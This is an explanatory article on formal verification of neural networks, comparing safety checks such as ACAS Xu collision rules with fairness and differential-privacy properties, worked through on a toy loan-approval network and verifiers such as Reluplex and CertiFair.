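# Verifying fairness and privacy properties of neural networks, compared with safety verification

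## How a verifier proves a safety property of a neural network

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network satisfies a stated property on every input in a stated set. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. It either finds a proof, finds an input that violates the property, or stops without an answer.

Neural network verification began with safety. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, date the first attempts to the early 2000s, most of them for aircraft systems. Interest revived around 2014, when researchers showed that tiny changes to an input can make an accurate network fail. Researchers have since also used verification to check whether a feature such as sex or race changes a decision (fairness) and how much one person's training record changes what a model reveals (privacy). Much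 of this later work reuses methods developed for safety.

### A network and a rule for it

A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum z. In this field the function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is active if z is positive, in which case it outputs z unchanged, and inactive if z is negative, in which case it outputs zero. Once training has set the weights, the network is a function made of linear pieces, one for each pattern of active and inactive units.

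A toy network for loan applications is small enough to check by hand. It takes an applicant's income x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a protected attribute a, which is 0 or 1. A protected attribute is a feature, such as sex or race, that should not affect the decision. The network has one hidden unit:

score(x, a) = ReLU(2x + 0.4a − 1) − 0.3

The bank approves the loan when the score is at least 0. An applicant with x = 0.7 and a = 0 has a hidden value of 0.4 and a score of 0.1, so the applicant gets the loan.

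A specification is a precise statement of what the network must do. It usually has two parts, which *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) calls the precondition (which inputs the rule covers) and the postcondition (what must be true of the outputs). For the loan network, one reasonable rule has the precondition "x is between 0.8 and 1, and a is 0 or 1" and the postcondition "the score is at least 0". This means the bank never turns down a high earner. A counterexample would be a high earner with a negative score.

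Even this small rule covers infinitely many incomes, so testing cannot check them all. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A verifier instead reasons about the whole set of inputs at once.

A verifier is sound if it declares a property proved only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it finds a proof or a counterexample for every verification problem it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

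### Two standard safety questions

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes that mapped sensor readings to steering advice, and they explored replacing it with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification work used 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that this is insufficient, because simulation cannot rule out bad behaviour between the simulated points.

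"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" introduces the Reluplex solver and uses it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One property covers an intruder aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and closing fast, with exact ranges for all five inputs. The networks recommend the advisory with the lowest score, so the property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score in that region. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applied.

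A counterexample proves that a network violates its specification, but people must decide which of the two is wrong. One rule required that after a "weak left" advisory, with large vertical separation, a network should either repeat "weak left" or declare the conflict over. Reluplex found an input that violated this rule. Simulations had already suggested that the network differed from the lookup table, and the input confirmed it, so the team planned to retrain the network. Another rule required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is far away and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their last advisory.

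The other standard question is whether a network is locally robust, meaning that its answer stays the same for every input near a given one. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input if it assigns the same label to every input whose coordinates each differ from the original by at most δ. For example, suppose only the income can vary for the loan applicant with x = 0.7 and a = 0. With δ = 0.04, the income ranges from 0.66 to 0.74 and the score from 0.02 to 0.18, so the approval is robust. With δ = 0.06 it is not, because an income of 0.64 gives a score of −0.02.

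Katz and colleagues ran this check at five arbitrary points of one ACAS Xu network. At the first point, Reluplex found a label-changing input for δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists for δ = 0.025, so the safety margin lies between those values. At the fifth point, the network was robust at every δ they tried, but the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1, because larger neighbourhoods leave more units undecided.

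A local certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one input. The collision rules cover whole regions of flight, and people can write such rules because distance and speed have clear meanings. Singh and colleagues note that this is much harder for images and text, where a single pixel or feature has no clear meaning, which is why so much of the literature is about local properties. Global robustness requires that any two nearby inputs, wherever they lie, get similar outputs. Checking it means running two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search cannot be confined to a small region. Katz and colleagues managed it only on small networks.

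### Bound propagation

The cheapest way to prove something about every input in a range is to push the range itself through the network. For the high-earner rule the steps are:

1. Income x lies in [0.8, 1], so 2x lies in [1.6, 2].
2. The attribute a is 0 or 1, so 0.4a lies in [0, 0.4].
3. Adding these and subtracting 1 puts the hidden unit's input in [0.6, 1.4].
4. That whole range is positive, so ReLU leaves it alone, and the hidden value lies in [0.6, 1.4].
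5. Subtracting 0.3 puts the score in [0.3, 1.1].

The lowest possible score is 0.3, so the bank approves everyone in the range, whatever their attribute. This completes the proof, which takes about as much arithmetic as evaluating the network twice.

The method can fail on a true property, though. Bunel and colleagues use a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and the output

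y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

The verifier must prove that y is always greater than −5. Each ReLU can reach 4, so bound propagation gives y ≥ −8, which is too loose to prove this. But the two units can never both be positive, because one's input is the negative of the other's, so y never drops below −4. Bound propagation with plain ranges misses this because it computes each unit's range separately, without tracking that the units depend on the same inputs.

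### Encoding a ReLU exactly

An exact method has to keep such connections. One way to do this is to write the whole network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need to be converted into this form.

Suppose a unit has input z and output h = max(0, z), and that bound propagation has already shown z to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Add a switch d that must be 0 or 1, and require:

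- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·d
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

If d = 0, the constraints h ≤ u·d and h ≥ 0 give h = 0, and h ≥ z then means that z must be zero or negative. The last constraint becomes 0 ≤ z − l, which is always true. If d = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then means that z must be zero or positive. The four inequalities and the switch therefore represent the ReLU exactly.

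A second rule for the loan network is that nobody with an income of 0.5 or less gets a loan. Bound propagation puts z in [−1, 0.4] and the score in [−0.3, 0.1]. This range includes scores on both sides of zero, so the bounds don't settle whether the rule holds. The MILP uses l = −1 and u = 0.4 and adds the negation of the rule, a score of at least 0, which means h ≥ 0.3. If d = 0, then h = 0 and the constraint fails. If d = 1, the constraint becomes 2x + 0.4a ≥ 1.3. For a = 0, this requires an income of at least 0.65, which is out of range, but for a = 1 an income of 0.45 is enough. The solver can return x = 0.5 and a = 1, with a score of 0.1, as a counterexample. If the constraints had no solution, that would have proved the rule.

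The verifier's speed depends largely on how tight the bounds l and u are. If a unit's input range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit is stable and needs no switch. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured the effect on a classifier of handwritten digits. Their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of the small neighbourhood being checked, the average rose to 58 seconds, and the number of cases the solver explored per image rose from about 2 to about 650. With tight bounds, they handled networks of more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one digit classifier, they found a label-changing perturbation of at most 0.1 per pixel for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest.

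### Branch and bound

MILP solvers and most specialised verifiers search by branch and bound, which keeps a list of open cases. For each case, the method quickly computes a lower bound on the output. If the bound proves the property for that case, the method removes the case from the list. If it finds an input in the case that violates the property, the search stops with a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the case in two and tries again, because smaller cases give tighter bounds.

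In the two-input example, a single split on the first ReLU is enough to complete the proof. If that ReLU is active, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, so the second ReLU outputs 0 and y ≥ −4. If it is inactive, it outputs 0 and the second ReLU outputs at most 4, so again y ≥ −4. Both bounds are above −5. Splitting on the inputs also works, but takes more splits here. Splitting x₁ at zero improves the bound only from −8 to −6, and splitting x₂ as well gives four boxes, each with a bound of −4. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs, but they recommend splitting on ReLUs for image networks, which have thousands of inputs. Splitting on ReLUs always terminates, because once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, only a linear program remains, which solvers handle efficiently.

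Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex fits this scheme. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by treating each ReLU's input and output as separate variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU function. It repairs violated linear constraints first, then mismatched ReLU pairs, and splits on a pair only after five repairs have failed to fix it. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often eliminated all the rest. Even so, proving the rule about the closing intruder took nearly 8 hours of computing across its 42 networks. Proving a rule about distant, slow intruders took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on four more.

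This was a clear advance at the time. On eight simpler queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all of them and the commercial MILP solver Gurobi solved three. Tjeng and colleagues then reported a MILP verifier that was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest perturbation that changes a label. A difference in the MILP encodings probably explains a good part of this reversal. Katz and colleagues had used one very large constant where Tjeng and colleagues used tight values of l and u.

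### Abstract interpretation

Bound propagation with plain ranges is the simplest case of abstract interpretation, a framework from the 1970s for analysing ordinary programs. Abstract interpretation replaces the exact set of values at each layer, which may be very complicated, with a simpler shape that contains it. Each layer has a rule that turns a shape covering all its inputs into a shape covering all its outputs. If the final shape lies inside the postcondition, the property holds. Otherwise, the network may violate the property, or the shape may extend outside the postcondition only because it includes values the network cannot produce.

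*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) lists three common shapes in order of increasing precision: boxes, zonotopes and general polytopes. A box gives each unit its own range of values. In a zonotope, each unit's value is a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns that range between −1 and 1, so two units that depend on the same unknown stay linked. A polytope allows further linear constraints among the unknowns.

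The two-input example needed that link. Let s = x₁ + x₂, which lies between −4 and 4. On that range, ReLU(s) lies between s/2 and s/2 + 2, and ReLU(−s) lies between −s/2 and −s/2 + 2. When these bounds are added, the s terms cancel, so ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) lies between 0 and 4, and y lies between −4 and 0. This proves the property without splitting, because the bounds keep s as a symbol until its terms cancel.

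Richer shapes are more precise but take longer to compute. According to Singh and colleagues, domains designed for neural networks now scale to networks with up to a million neurons or more than 100 layers. These domains are incomplete on their own, but complete verifiers typically use them for the bounding step in branch and bound.

### Why exact answers are expensive, and what "unknown" means

In the worst case, an exact method has to check on/off patterns one by one, and a network with 300 undecided ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ of them, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Better engineering is unlikely to remove this problem, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Proposed answers to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds an answer quickly. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

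Katz and colleagues argued that verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard by converting 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, into a verification question. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the task is to make at least one item in every clause true. In the conversion, true is 1, false is 0, and the negation of q is 1 − q. If a clause's three items have values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when at least one of them is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the verifier checks whether the output can reach n. Any input that reaches n solves the 3-SAT problem, so a fast verifier could also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

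*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired two gaps in the original NP-completeness proof. Network inputs are real numbers, and the construction meant to keep them close to 0 or 1 also allowed 0.5. The argument that counterexamples are easy to check was also incomplete because it did not limit how many digits a counterexample might need. The replacement argument guesses whether each ReLU is on or off, then solves a linear program. The difficulty therefore comes from the on/off choices, and the problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Without such a limit, it is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

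NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical questions are far easier. But some runs will end without an answer. An incomplete verifier may find bounds that are too loose, as with y ≥ −8 above. A complete verifier may run out of time, and Tjeng and colleagues point out that under a time limit it behaves like an incomplete one. Reluplex timed out on the rule that one ACAS Xu network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. The timeout is not evidence that the network is safe or unsafe, and a longer run or a tighter bound might settle the question. The annual verifier competition, where ACAS Xu is still a benchmark, accordingly gives no points for "unknown", gives 10 for a correct proof or counterexample, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

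A verifier with a soundness proof can still give wrong answers. The proof for Reluplex assumes exact arithmetic, but the program that checked the aircraft networks used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and reset the calculation when the error grew too large, but they state that this does not guarantee soundness. Counterexamples are less vulnerable to this problem because anyone can check one by running the network on it.

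## What fairness and privacy properties say

The collision rules and the high-earner rule each judge one input at a time. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, write the precondition as a set X of inputs and the postcondition as a set Y of outputs, so a network N satisfies the rule if

for every x in X, N(x) is in Y.

Fairness and privacy properties mostly differ in form from safety properties. Whether a bank treats an applicant unfairly depends on how it treats other applicants, and whether a network reveals someone's record depends on what training would have produced without it.

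### Changing only the protected attribute

The simplest fairness property requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute get the same decision. Write D(x, a) for the decision on a person with protected attribute a and other features x. Then

for every x and every two values a and a′, D(x, a) = D(x, a′).

Boetius and Leue call this dependency fairness. It covers pairs of inputs anywhere in the input space, including inputs that describe people unlike anyone in the training data. Urban, Christakis and colleagues call the same requirement causal fairness in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019). They also allow narrower versions, such as requiring that gender not change the decision for Hispanic people over 45.

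The loan network fails this test. It approves applicants with a = 0 at incomes of 0.65 or more, and applicants with a = 1 at incomes of 0.45 or more. At an income of 0.5, it refuses an applicant with a = 0 (score −0.3) and approves one with a = 1 (score 0.1). These two applicants together form a counterexample, but neither decision is one alone, because a bank could reasonably refuse or approve someone with that income. There is such a pair at every income from 0.45 to just below 0.65.

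### Similar people, similar decisions

Dependency fairness places no limit on how differently the bank treats two people whose incomes differ by a tiny amount. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a broader principle in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011): people who are similar with respect to a task should get similar treatment. This is the general form of individual fairness, and it needs a distance d(p, q) that measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand. Their classifier M gives each person a probability for each outcome, and the requirement is

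for every two people p and q, the distance between M(p) and M(q) is at most d(p, q).

For a yes-or-no decision, the distance between M(p) and M(q) is the difference between the two approval probabilities. If d(p, q) is 0.1, approval chances of 60% and 70% are acceptable, but 60% and 75% are not.

This is a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast an output can change as the input changes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) gives a version for a network's scores, |N(p) − N(q)| ≤ L·d(p, q) for some constant L. It also gives a weaker local version, in which two people's scores may differ by at most τ whenever the people are within a fixed distance of each other.

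These conditions use probabilities or scores because a yes-or-no decision has to change abruptly somewhere. If every two people within some small distance had to get the same decision, the decision could never change along a series of small steps from one applicant to another. Such a series can connect any two applicants, so only a network that gives everyone the same answer would pass. Boetius and Leue make the same point about global robustness.

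The result depends heavily on the choice of d. Suppose d counts only the difference in income. The two applicants with an income of 0.5 are then at distance zero, but their scores differ by 0.4, so the loan network fails for every L. Now suppose d = |x − x′| + 0.2|a − a′|. The hidden unit's input changes by at most 2|x − x′| + 0.4|a − a′|, which is 2d, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the network passes with L = 2 and a verifier could soundly certify it. But whoever chose the weight of 0.2 had already judged, before the verifier ran, that the protected attribute is a legitimate reason for different scores.

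### Rates across groups

Group fairness compares rates of decisions. Let A be the protected attribute, and let Ŷ = 1 mean that the bank approves the loan. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Equal opportunity makes the comparison only among people with a good true outcome, Y = 1, such as applicants who would repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

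Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced this criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), along with equalized odds, a stricter criterion that also requires the same equality for people with Y = 0.

All these criteria are defined over a population, so they depend on who applies as well as on the network. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group 0 and from 0 to 0.8 in group 1. The loan network then approves 43.75% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity exactly, although it fails dependency fairness.

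If the network no longer uses the attribute, everyone needs an income of 0.65. The network then satisfies dependency fairness but approves 43.75% of group 0 and only 18.75% of group 1, so neither property implies the other.

Group criteria also conflict with one another. Suppose that applicants repay exactly when their income is at least 0.5. The original loan network then approves 70% of the good borrowers in group 0 and all of those in group 1, so it fails equal opportunity even though it satisfies demographic parity. A perfect predictor of repayment would satisfy equal opportunity but fail demographic parity, because it would approve 62.5% of group 0 and 37.5% of group 1. More broadly, Vidal and Ferry explain that when groups repay at different rates, a classifier generally cannot have both equal error rates and predictive parity. Predictive parity requires that approved applicants repay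 equally often in each group. A certificate for one criterion is therefore not evidence that a network satisfies the others.

Treating similar people similarly, which *Fairness Through Awareness* formalizes as a Lipschitz condition, does not guarantee that two groups receive outcomes at equal rates. The paper proves that the condition implies such demographic parity if and only if the groups are close in earthmover distance, roughly the least total change needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's. When the groups differ a lot, equal rates require relaxing the condition to some degree.

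### The proxy objection

The attribute-blind network passed the dependency fairness test because it had no protected attribute for the test to change. Boetius and Leue call the criterion "overly simplistic" for this reason. Other inputs can carry the same information, such as a ZIP code that suggests an applicant's race.

Suppose the bank replaces a in the loan network with the applicant's district b, which is also 0 or 1 and matches a for 90% of applicants at every income. Suppose also that incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. The original network approves 35% of group 0 and 55% of group 1, while the district network approves 37% and 53%. Changing a no longer affects the decision, so a verifier can prove dependency fairness, but the gap in approval rates only falls from 20 to 16 percentage points.

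*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses separate measures for disparate treatment and disparate impact, two legal concepts of discrimination. The treatment measure is based on how many people would get a different decision if only their protected attribute changed. The impact measure, net preference, applies one group's acceptance rule to both groups and compares the resulting rates. Shuffling the race column before training, which breaks its link with the outcome, did not greatly reduce net preference. Adding training examples for people whose decisions depended on the protected attribute did, and the resulting networks relied much less on proxies.

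One reply is to test the proxy itself. Urban and colleagues let the user choose the sensitive inputs, and the user can select the ZIP code. In the example, selecting the district exposes the same unfair pairs as before. But the user has to know which inputs are proxies, and legitimate inputs can be proxies too. If one group earns less, income carries information about the group, and a bank that protected both income and district would have nothing left to base its decisions on.

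**Learned similarity metrics.** A suitable distance can give little or no weight to the district, so that people who differ mainly in where they live count as similar. Choosing such a distance is difficult. *Machine learning fairness notions*, a 2020 survey, gives the example of deciding how close a job applicant with a bachelor's degree and one year of experience is to one with a master's degree and the same experience. Researchers have tried to learn distances from data or from people. Vidal and Ferry describe a method whose distance discounts the directions in the data that are linked to protected attributes. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs, but notes that no method can guarantee fairness for all pairs from such a sample. A verifier can still prove that the Lipschitz condition holds for every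 pair under a learned distance, but the proof does not show that the distance measures similarity correctly.

**Causal models.** Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require the same decision in the actual world and in one where the person had belonged to a different group. Their definition needs a causal model, which consists of unobserved background factors U, the observed features, and equations for how each feature arises from the others. It requires that, for every outcome y and every two attribute values a and a′,

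P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | x, a).

To evaluate the right-hand side for one person:

1. Infer the background factors U from the person's actual features.
2. Change the attribute from a to a′.
3. Use the equations to recompute every feature that the attribute affects.
4. Run the network on the new features.

Suppose that pay discrimination lowers incomes in group 1 by 0.2, so x = u − 0.2a, where u is what the person would otherwise earn. The hidden unit's input in the loan network becomes 2(u − 0.2a) + 0.4a − 1 = 2u − 1. The attribute cancels out, so the loan network is counterfactually fair even though it fails dependency fairness. In the attribute-blind network, the input is 2u − 0.4a − 1, which still depends on a, so that network is counterfactually unfair despite passing dependency fairness.

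The terminology obscures this difference. In the "causal fairness" that Urban and colleagues verify, only the chosen inputs change. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains even counterfactual fairness in this weaker way, as an unchanged decision "provided all other attributes remain constant". In Kusner and colleagues' definition, other features that depend on the attribute in the causal model change too. Readers of a "causal" or "counterfactual" certificate therefore need to check whether the tool used a causal model.

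The causal reply also depends on choosing the right causal model. Suppose the attribute has no effect on income, and the income gap arises because a person's region influences both. The data could look the same, but changing the attribute would now leave income unchanged, and the loan network would be counterfactually unfair.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, argues that for any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, someone can choose a causal model that fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually unfair. Silva was replying to Rosenblatt (2022), *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, which argued that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity and that a predictor satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Silva's argument matters more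 for verification because it means that neither the network's weights nor the observed data can determine whether the network is counterfactually fair.

A group measure that compares approval rates reveals the district network's gap of 16 percentage points, even if no one has identified the proxy. But a network can have equal approval rates across groups and still treat individuals unequally, as the original loan network did. Calculating the rates also requires a reliable description of the population.

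### Differential privacy

Privacy properties compare training sets. Suppose a bank trains a network on past borrowers' records and then publishes it. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much the published network can depend on any one record. Let M be a randomised training algorithm, and call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible networks,

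P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

The definition requires similar datasets to give similar probabilities of each trained network, much as the Lipschitz condition for individual fairness requires similar people to get similar probabilities of each decision.

ε can be read as a limit on membership inference, which means working out from a model whether a record was in its training data. Suppose an attacker knows every other record and thinks there is a 50% chance that yours was included. With δ = 0, seeing the network can raise that estimate to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is about 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8. A small ε therefore limits every membership inference attack, but an ε of 8 rules out very little.

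δ allows some probability of exceeding that limit, and δ needs to be very small. An algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record out of n satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, although it exposes one person's entire record every time.

Differential privacy is a property of the training algorithm, and nobody can determine it from a finished network. Consider two algorithms:

- The constant algorithm never looks at its data and always returns the loan network. It is perfectly private, with ε = 0 and δ = 0.
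- The leaky algorithm returns the loan network if Maria's record is in the data and a different network otherwise. Its output reveals whether her record is there, so it has no finite ε for any δ below 1.

If Maria's record is in the data, both algorithms return the same weights. No analysis of those weights can show which algorithm produced them, so none can establish ε. A proof must examine how training works, including the random noise it adds. Tests on a finished network can still find leaks, but finding none does not prove that training was private. Individual differential privacy is a weaker notion that protects only the neighbours of one actual dataset, but it still involves comparing more than one training set.

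### Hyperproperties

Computer security has a general theory of properties that compare several runs of a system. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system as the set of all its possible runs. An ordinary property, or trace property, is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if each of its runs is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, so it can depend on how runs relate to one another. Every trace property can also be written as a hyperproperty, but people usually reserve the word for properties that require comparing runs.

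Two of their examples closely match fairness properties. The first, noninterference, requires that commands from users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Replacing the secret commands with the protected attribute and the observations with the decision gives dependency fairness. The second example limits the mean response time over all runs. Whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are, just as one refusal affects demographic parity only through the overall rate.

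| Property | What it compares | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | Nothing; each input stands alone | One input |
| Dependency fairness | Inputs that differ only in the attribute | A pair with different decisions |
| Similarity-based fairness | Any two people, given a distance | A pair whose outputs differ too much |
| Demographic parity, equal opportunity | Whole groups, given a population | Unequal rates |
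| Differential privacy | Training on neighbouring datasets | Two datasets and a set of networks whose probabilities differ too much |

A certificate that a safety rule or dependency fairness holds for all applicants also covers any subset of them. Clarkson and Schneider point out that hyperproperties in general do not carry over to subsets of a system's behaviour. Demographic parity, for example, can hold for a population but fail for part of it. In the population where the loan network approves 43.75% of each group, it refuses everyone in group 0 and approves everyone in group 1 among applicants with incomes from 0.45 up to 0.65.

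Hyperproperties also arise outside fairness and privacy, for example in global robustness and in aviation. Urban's slides on *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* describe a network that warns pilots when an aircraft may overrun the runway. The warning must not change when only the altitude of the measurement changes. This requirement has the same formula as dependency fairness, with altitude as the protected attribute. Existing safety verifiers can check such properties with the two-copy approach used for global robustness.

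## Proving that a protected attribute never changes the decision

A standard safety verifier looks for a single bad input, but a counterexample to dependency fairness is a pair of people who differ only in the protected attribute but receive different decisions. To check such pairs, researchers use self-composition, a technique from software verification that joins two copies of a program into one, so that a single run of the combined program represents two runs of the original. When the program is a neural network, they call the combination a product network.

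### Two copies of one network

Khedr and Shoukry (2023), in *CertiFair*, place the two copies side by side. If a layer of the original network has weights W and biases b, the same layer of the product network has

weights [W 0; 0 W] and biases [b; b],

where the semicolon starts a new row. The zeros keep the copies apart, so each one handles its own applicant exactly as the original network would. A final layer outputs |D(p) − D(q)|, which is 1 if applicants p and q get different decisions and 0 if they get the same one. ReLUs can compute the absolute value, because |v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v). Fairness is now an ordinary safety rule. The precondition ties the two applicants' features together, and the postcondition requires an output of 0.

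In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) use two copies of the network, one for each applicant. The copies share every input except the protected attribute, which is set separately for each. Huang, Hong and Yu prove that the original network has an unfair pair exactly when some valid input makes the two copies give different decisions.

In the loan example, both copies receive the same income x. The first has a = 0 and the second has a = 1:

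score₀ = ReLU(2x − 1) − 0.3

score₁ = ReLU(2x − 0.6) − 0.3

The verifier searches for an income at which one score is negative and the other is not. It can return x = 0.5, which gives the unfair pair from earlier, with scores of −0.3 and 0.1.

Bound propagation is enough to prove that both copies approve everyone with an income between 0.7 and 0.8, so the attribute makes no difference in this range. In the first copy, 2x − 1 lies in [0.4, 0.6], so the score lies in [0.1, 0.3]. In the second, 2x − 0.6 lies in [0.8, 1], so the score lies in [0.5, 0.7].

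In harder cases, the second copy can square the number of on/off patterns that the verifier has to search.

### What separate bounds miss

The proof for incomes between 0.7 and 0.8 bounded each copy separately. This worked because both ranges lay above zero, but it can fail even on a network that is obviously fair. Suppose the bank removes the attribute, so that both copies compute ReLU(2x − 1) − 0.3. For incomes between 0.6 and 0.7, each score lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Separate bounds can't rule out that one copy scores −0.1 while the other scores 0.1, even though both copies receive the same income and therefore give the same score. Splitting the range doesn't solve the problem, because any range with incomes on both sides of 0.65, however narrow, still contains both decisions.

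The remedy is to bound the difference between the copies directly. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a verifier called RaVeN that adds an extra node for each unit, representing the difference between the unit's values in the two copies, and bounds these differences layer by layer. In the network without the attribute, the difference starts at zero and stays there, which proves fairness at every income in one pass.

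The same method gives a partial result for the original loan network. The inputs to the two hidden units always differ by 0.4, and a ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs or reverses their order. The second score is therefore 0 to 0.4 higher than the first at every income, which proves that nobody loses a loan by having a = 1. Bounding the two scores separately over all incomes shows only that their difference lies between −1 and 1.4.

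### CertiFair: a verifier and a training penalty

Khedr and Shoukry count two people as similar if each feature i differs by at most a tolerance δᵢ. If every tolerance except the protected attribute's is zero, this gives dependency fairness. A stricter version also allows small differences in numerical features such as age, so more pairs must get the same decision.

The CertiFair tool passes the product network to an existing verifier, PeregriNN. PeregriNN replaces each undecided ReLU with a triangle that contains its graph, which turns the search into a linear program. If the linear program has no solution, the network has no unfair pair. Otherwise PeregriNN refines the approximation until it finds a real counterexample or rules one out, so the method is sound and complete.

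Khedr and Shoukry tested the verifier on four datasets common in this field. Adult uses US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The others concern credit risk (German Credit), reoffending by criminal defendants (COMPAS), and passing the bar exam (Law School). The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 20 units each, or 30 for German Credit. The researchers divided the possible inputs into parts, one for each combination of categorical feature values, and measured the percentage of parts in which the verifier found no unfair pair.

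Ordinary training did badly on this measure, so they added a fairness penalty. Training then minimises

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × B,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and B is an upper bound on how far the network's outputs for two people can differ. The table gives the results for dependency fairness.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, fair training |
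|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.55% | 82.33% | 1.77% | 97.86% |
| German Credit | 75.30% | 72.66% | 14.81% | 92.59% |
| COMPAS | 68.30% | 65.08% | 47.22% | 100% |
| Law School | 87.60% | 84.90% | 34.16% | 70.10% |

These large gains came with an accuracy loss of at most about three percentage points. Training took less than 20 minutes in the worst case, while Khedr and Shoukry report that an earlier MILP-based method needed nine hours for a single layer of 100 units.

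The penalty is cruder than the verifier, however. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) criticises Khedr and Shoukry for ignoring the dependencies between the two copies. The criticism clearly applies to B, which covers every pair of people, similar or not. The loan network's scores range from −0.3 to 1.1, so B would be at least 1.4, even though the attribute alone never changes a score by more than 0.4. Reducing B therefore pushes all applicants' scores closer together, including those of applicants with very different incomes. If B reaches zero, the network is certainly fair, but only because it gives everyone the same score.

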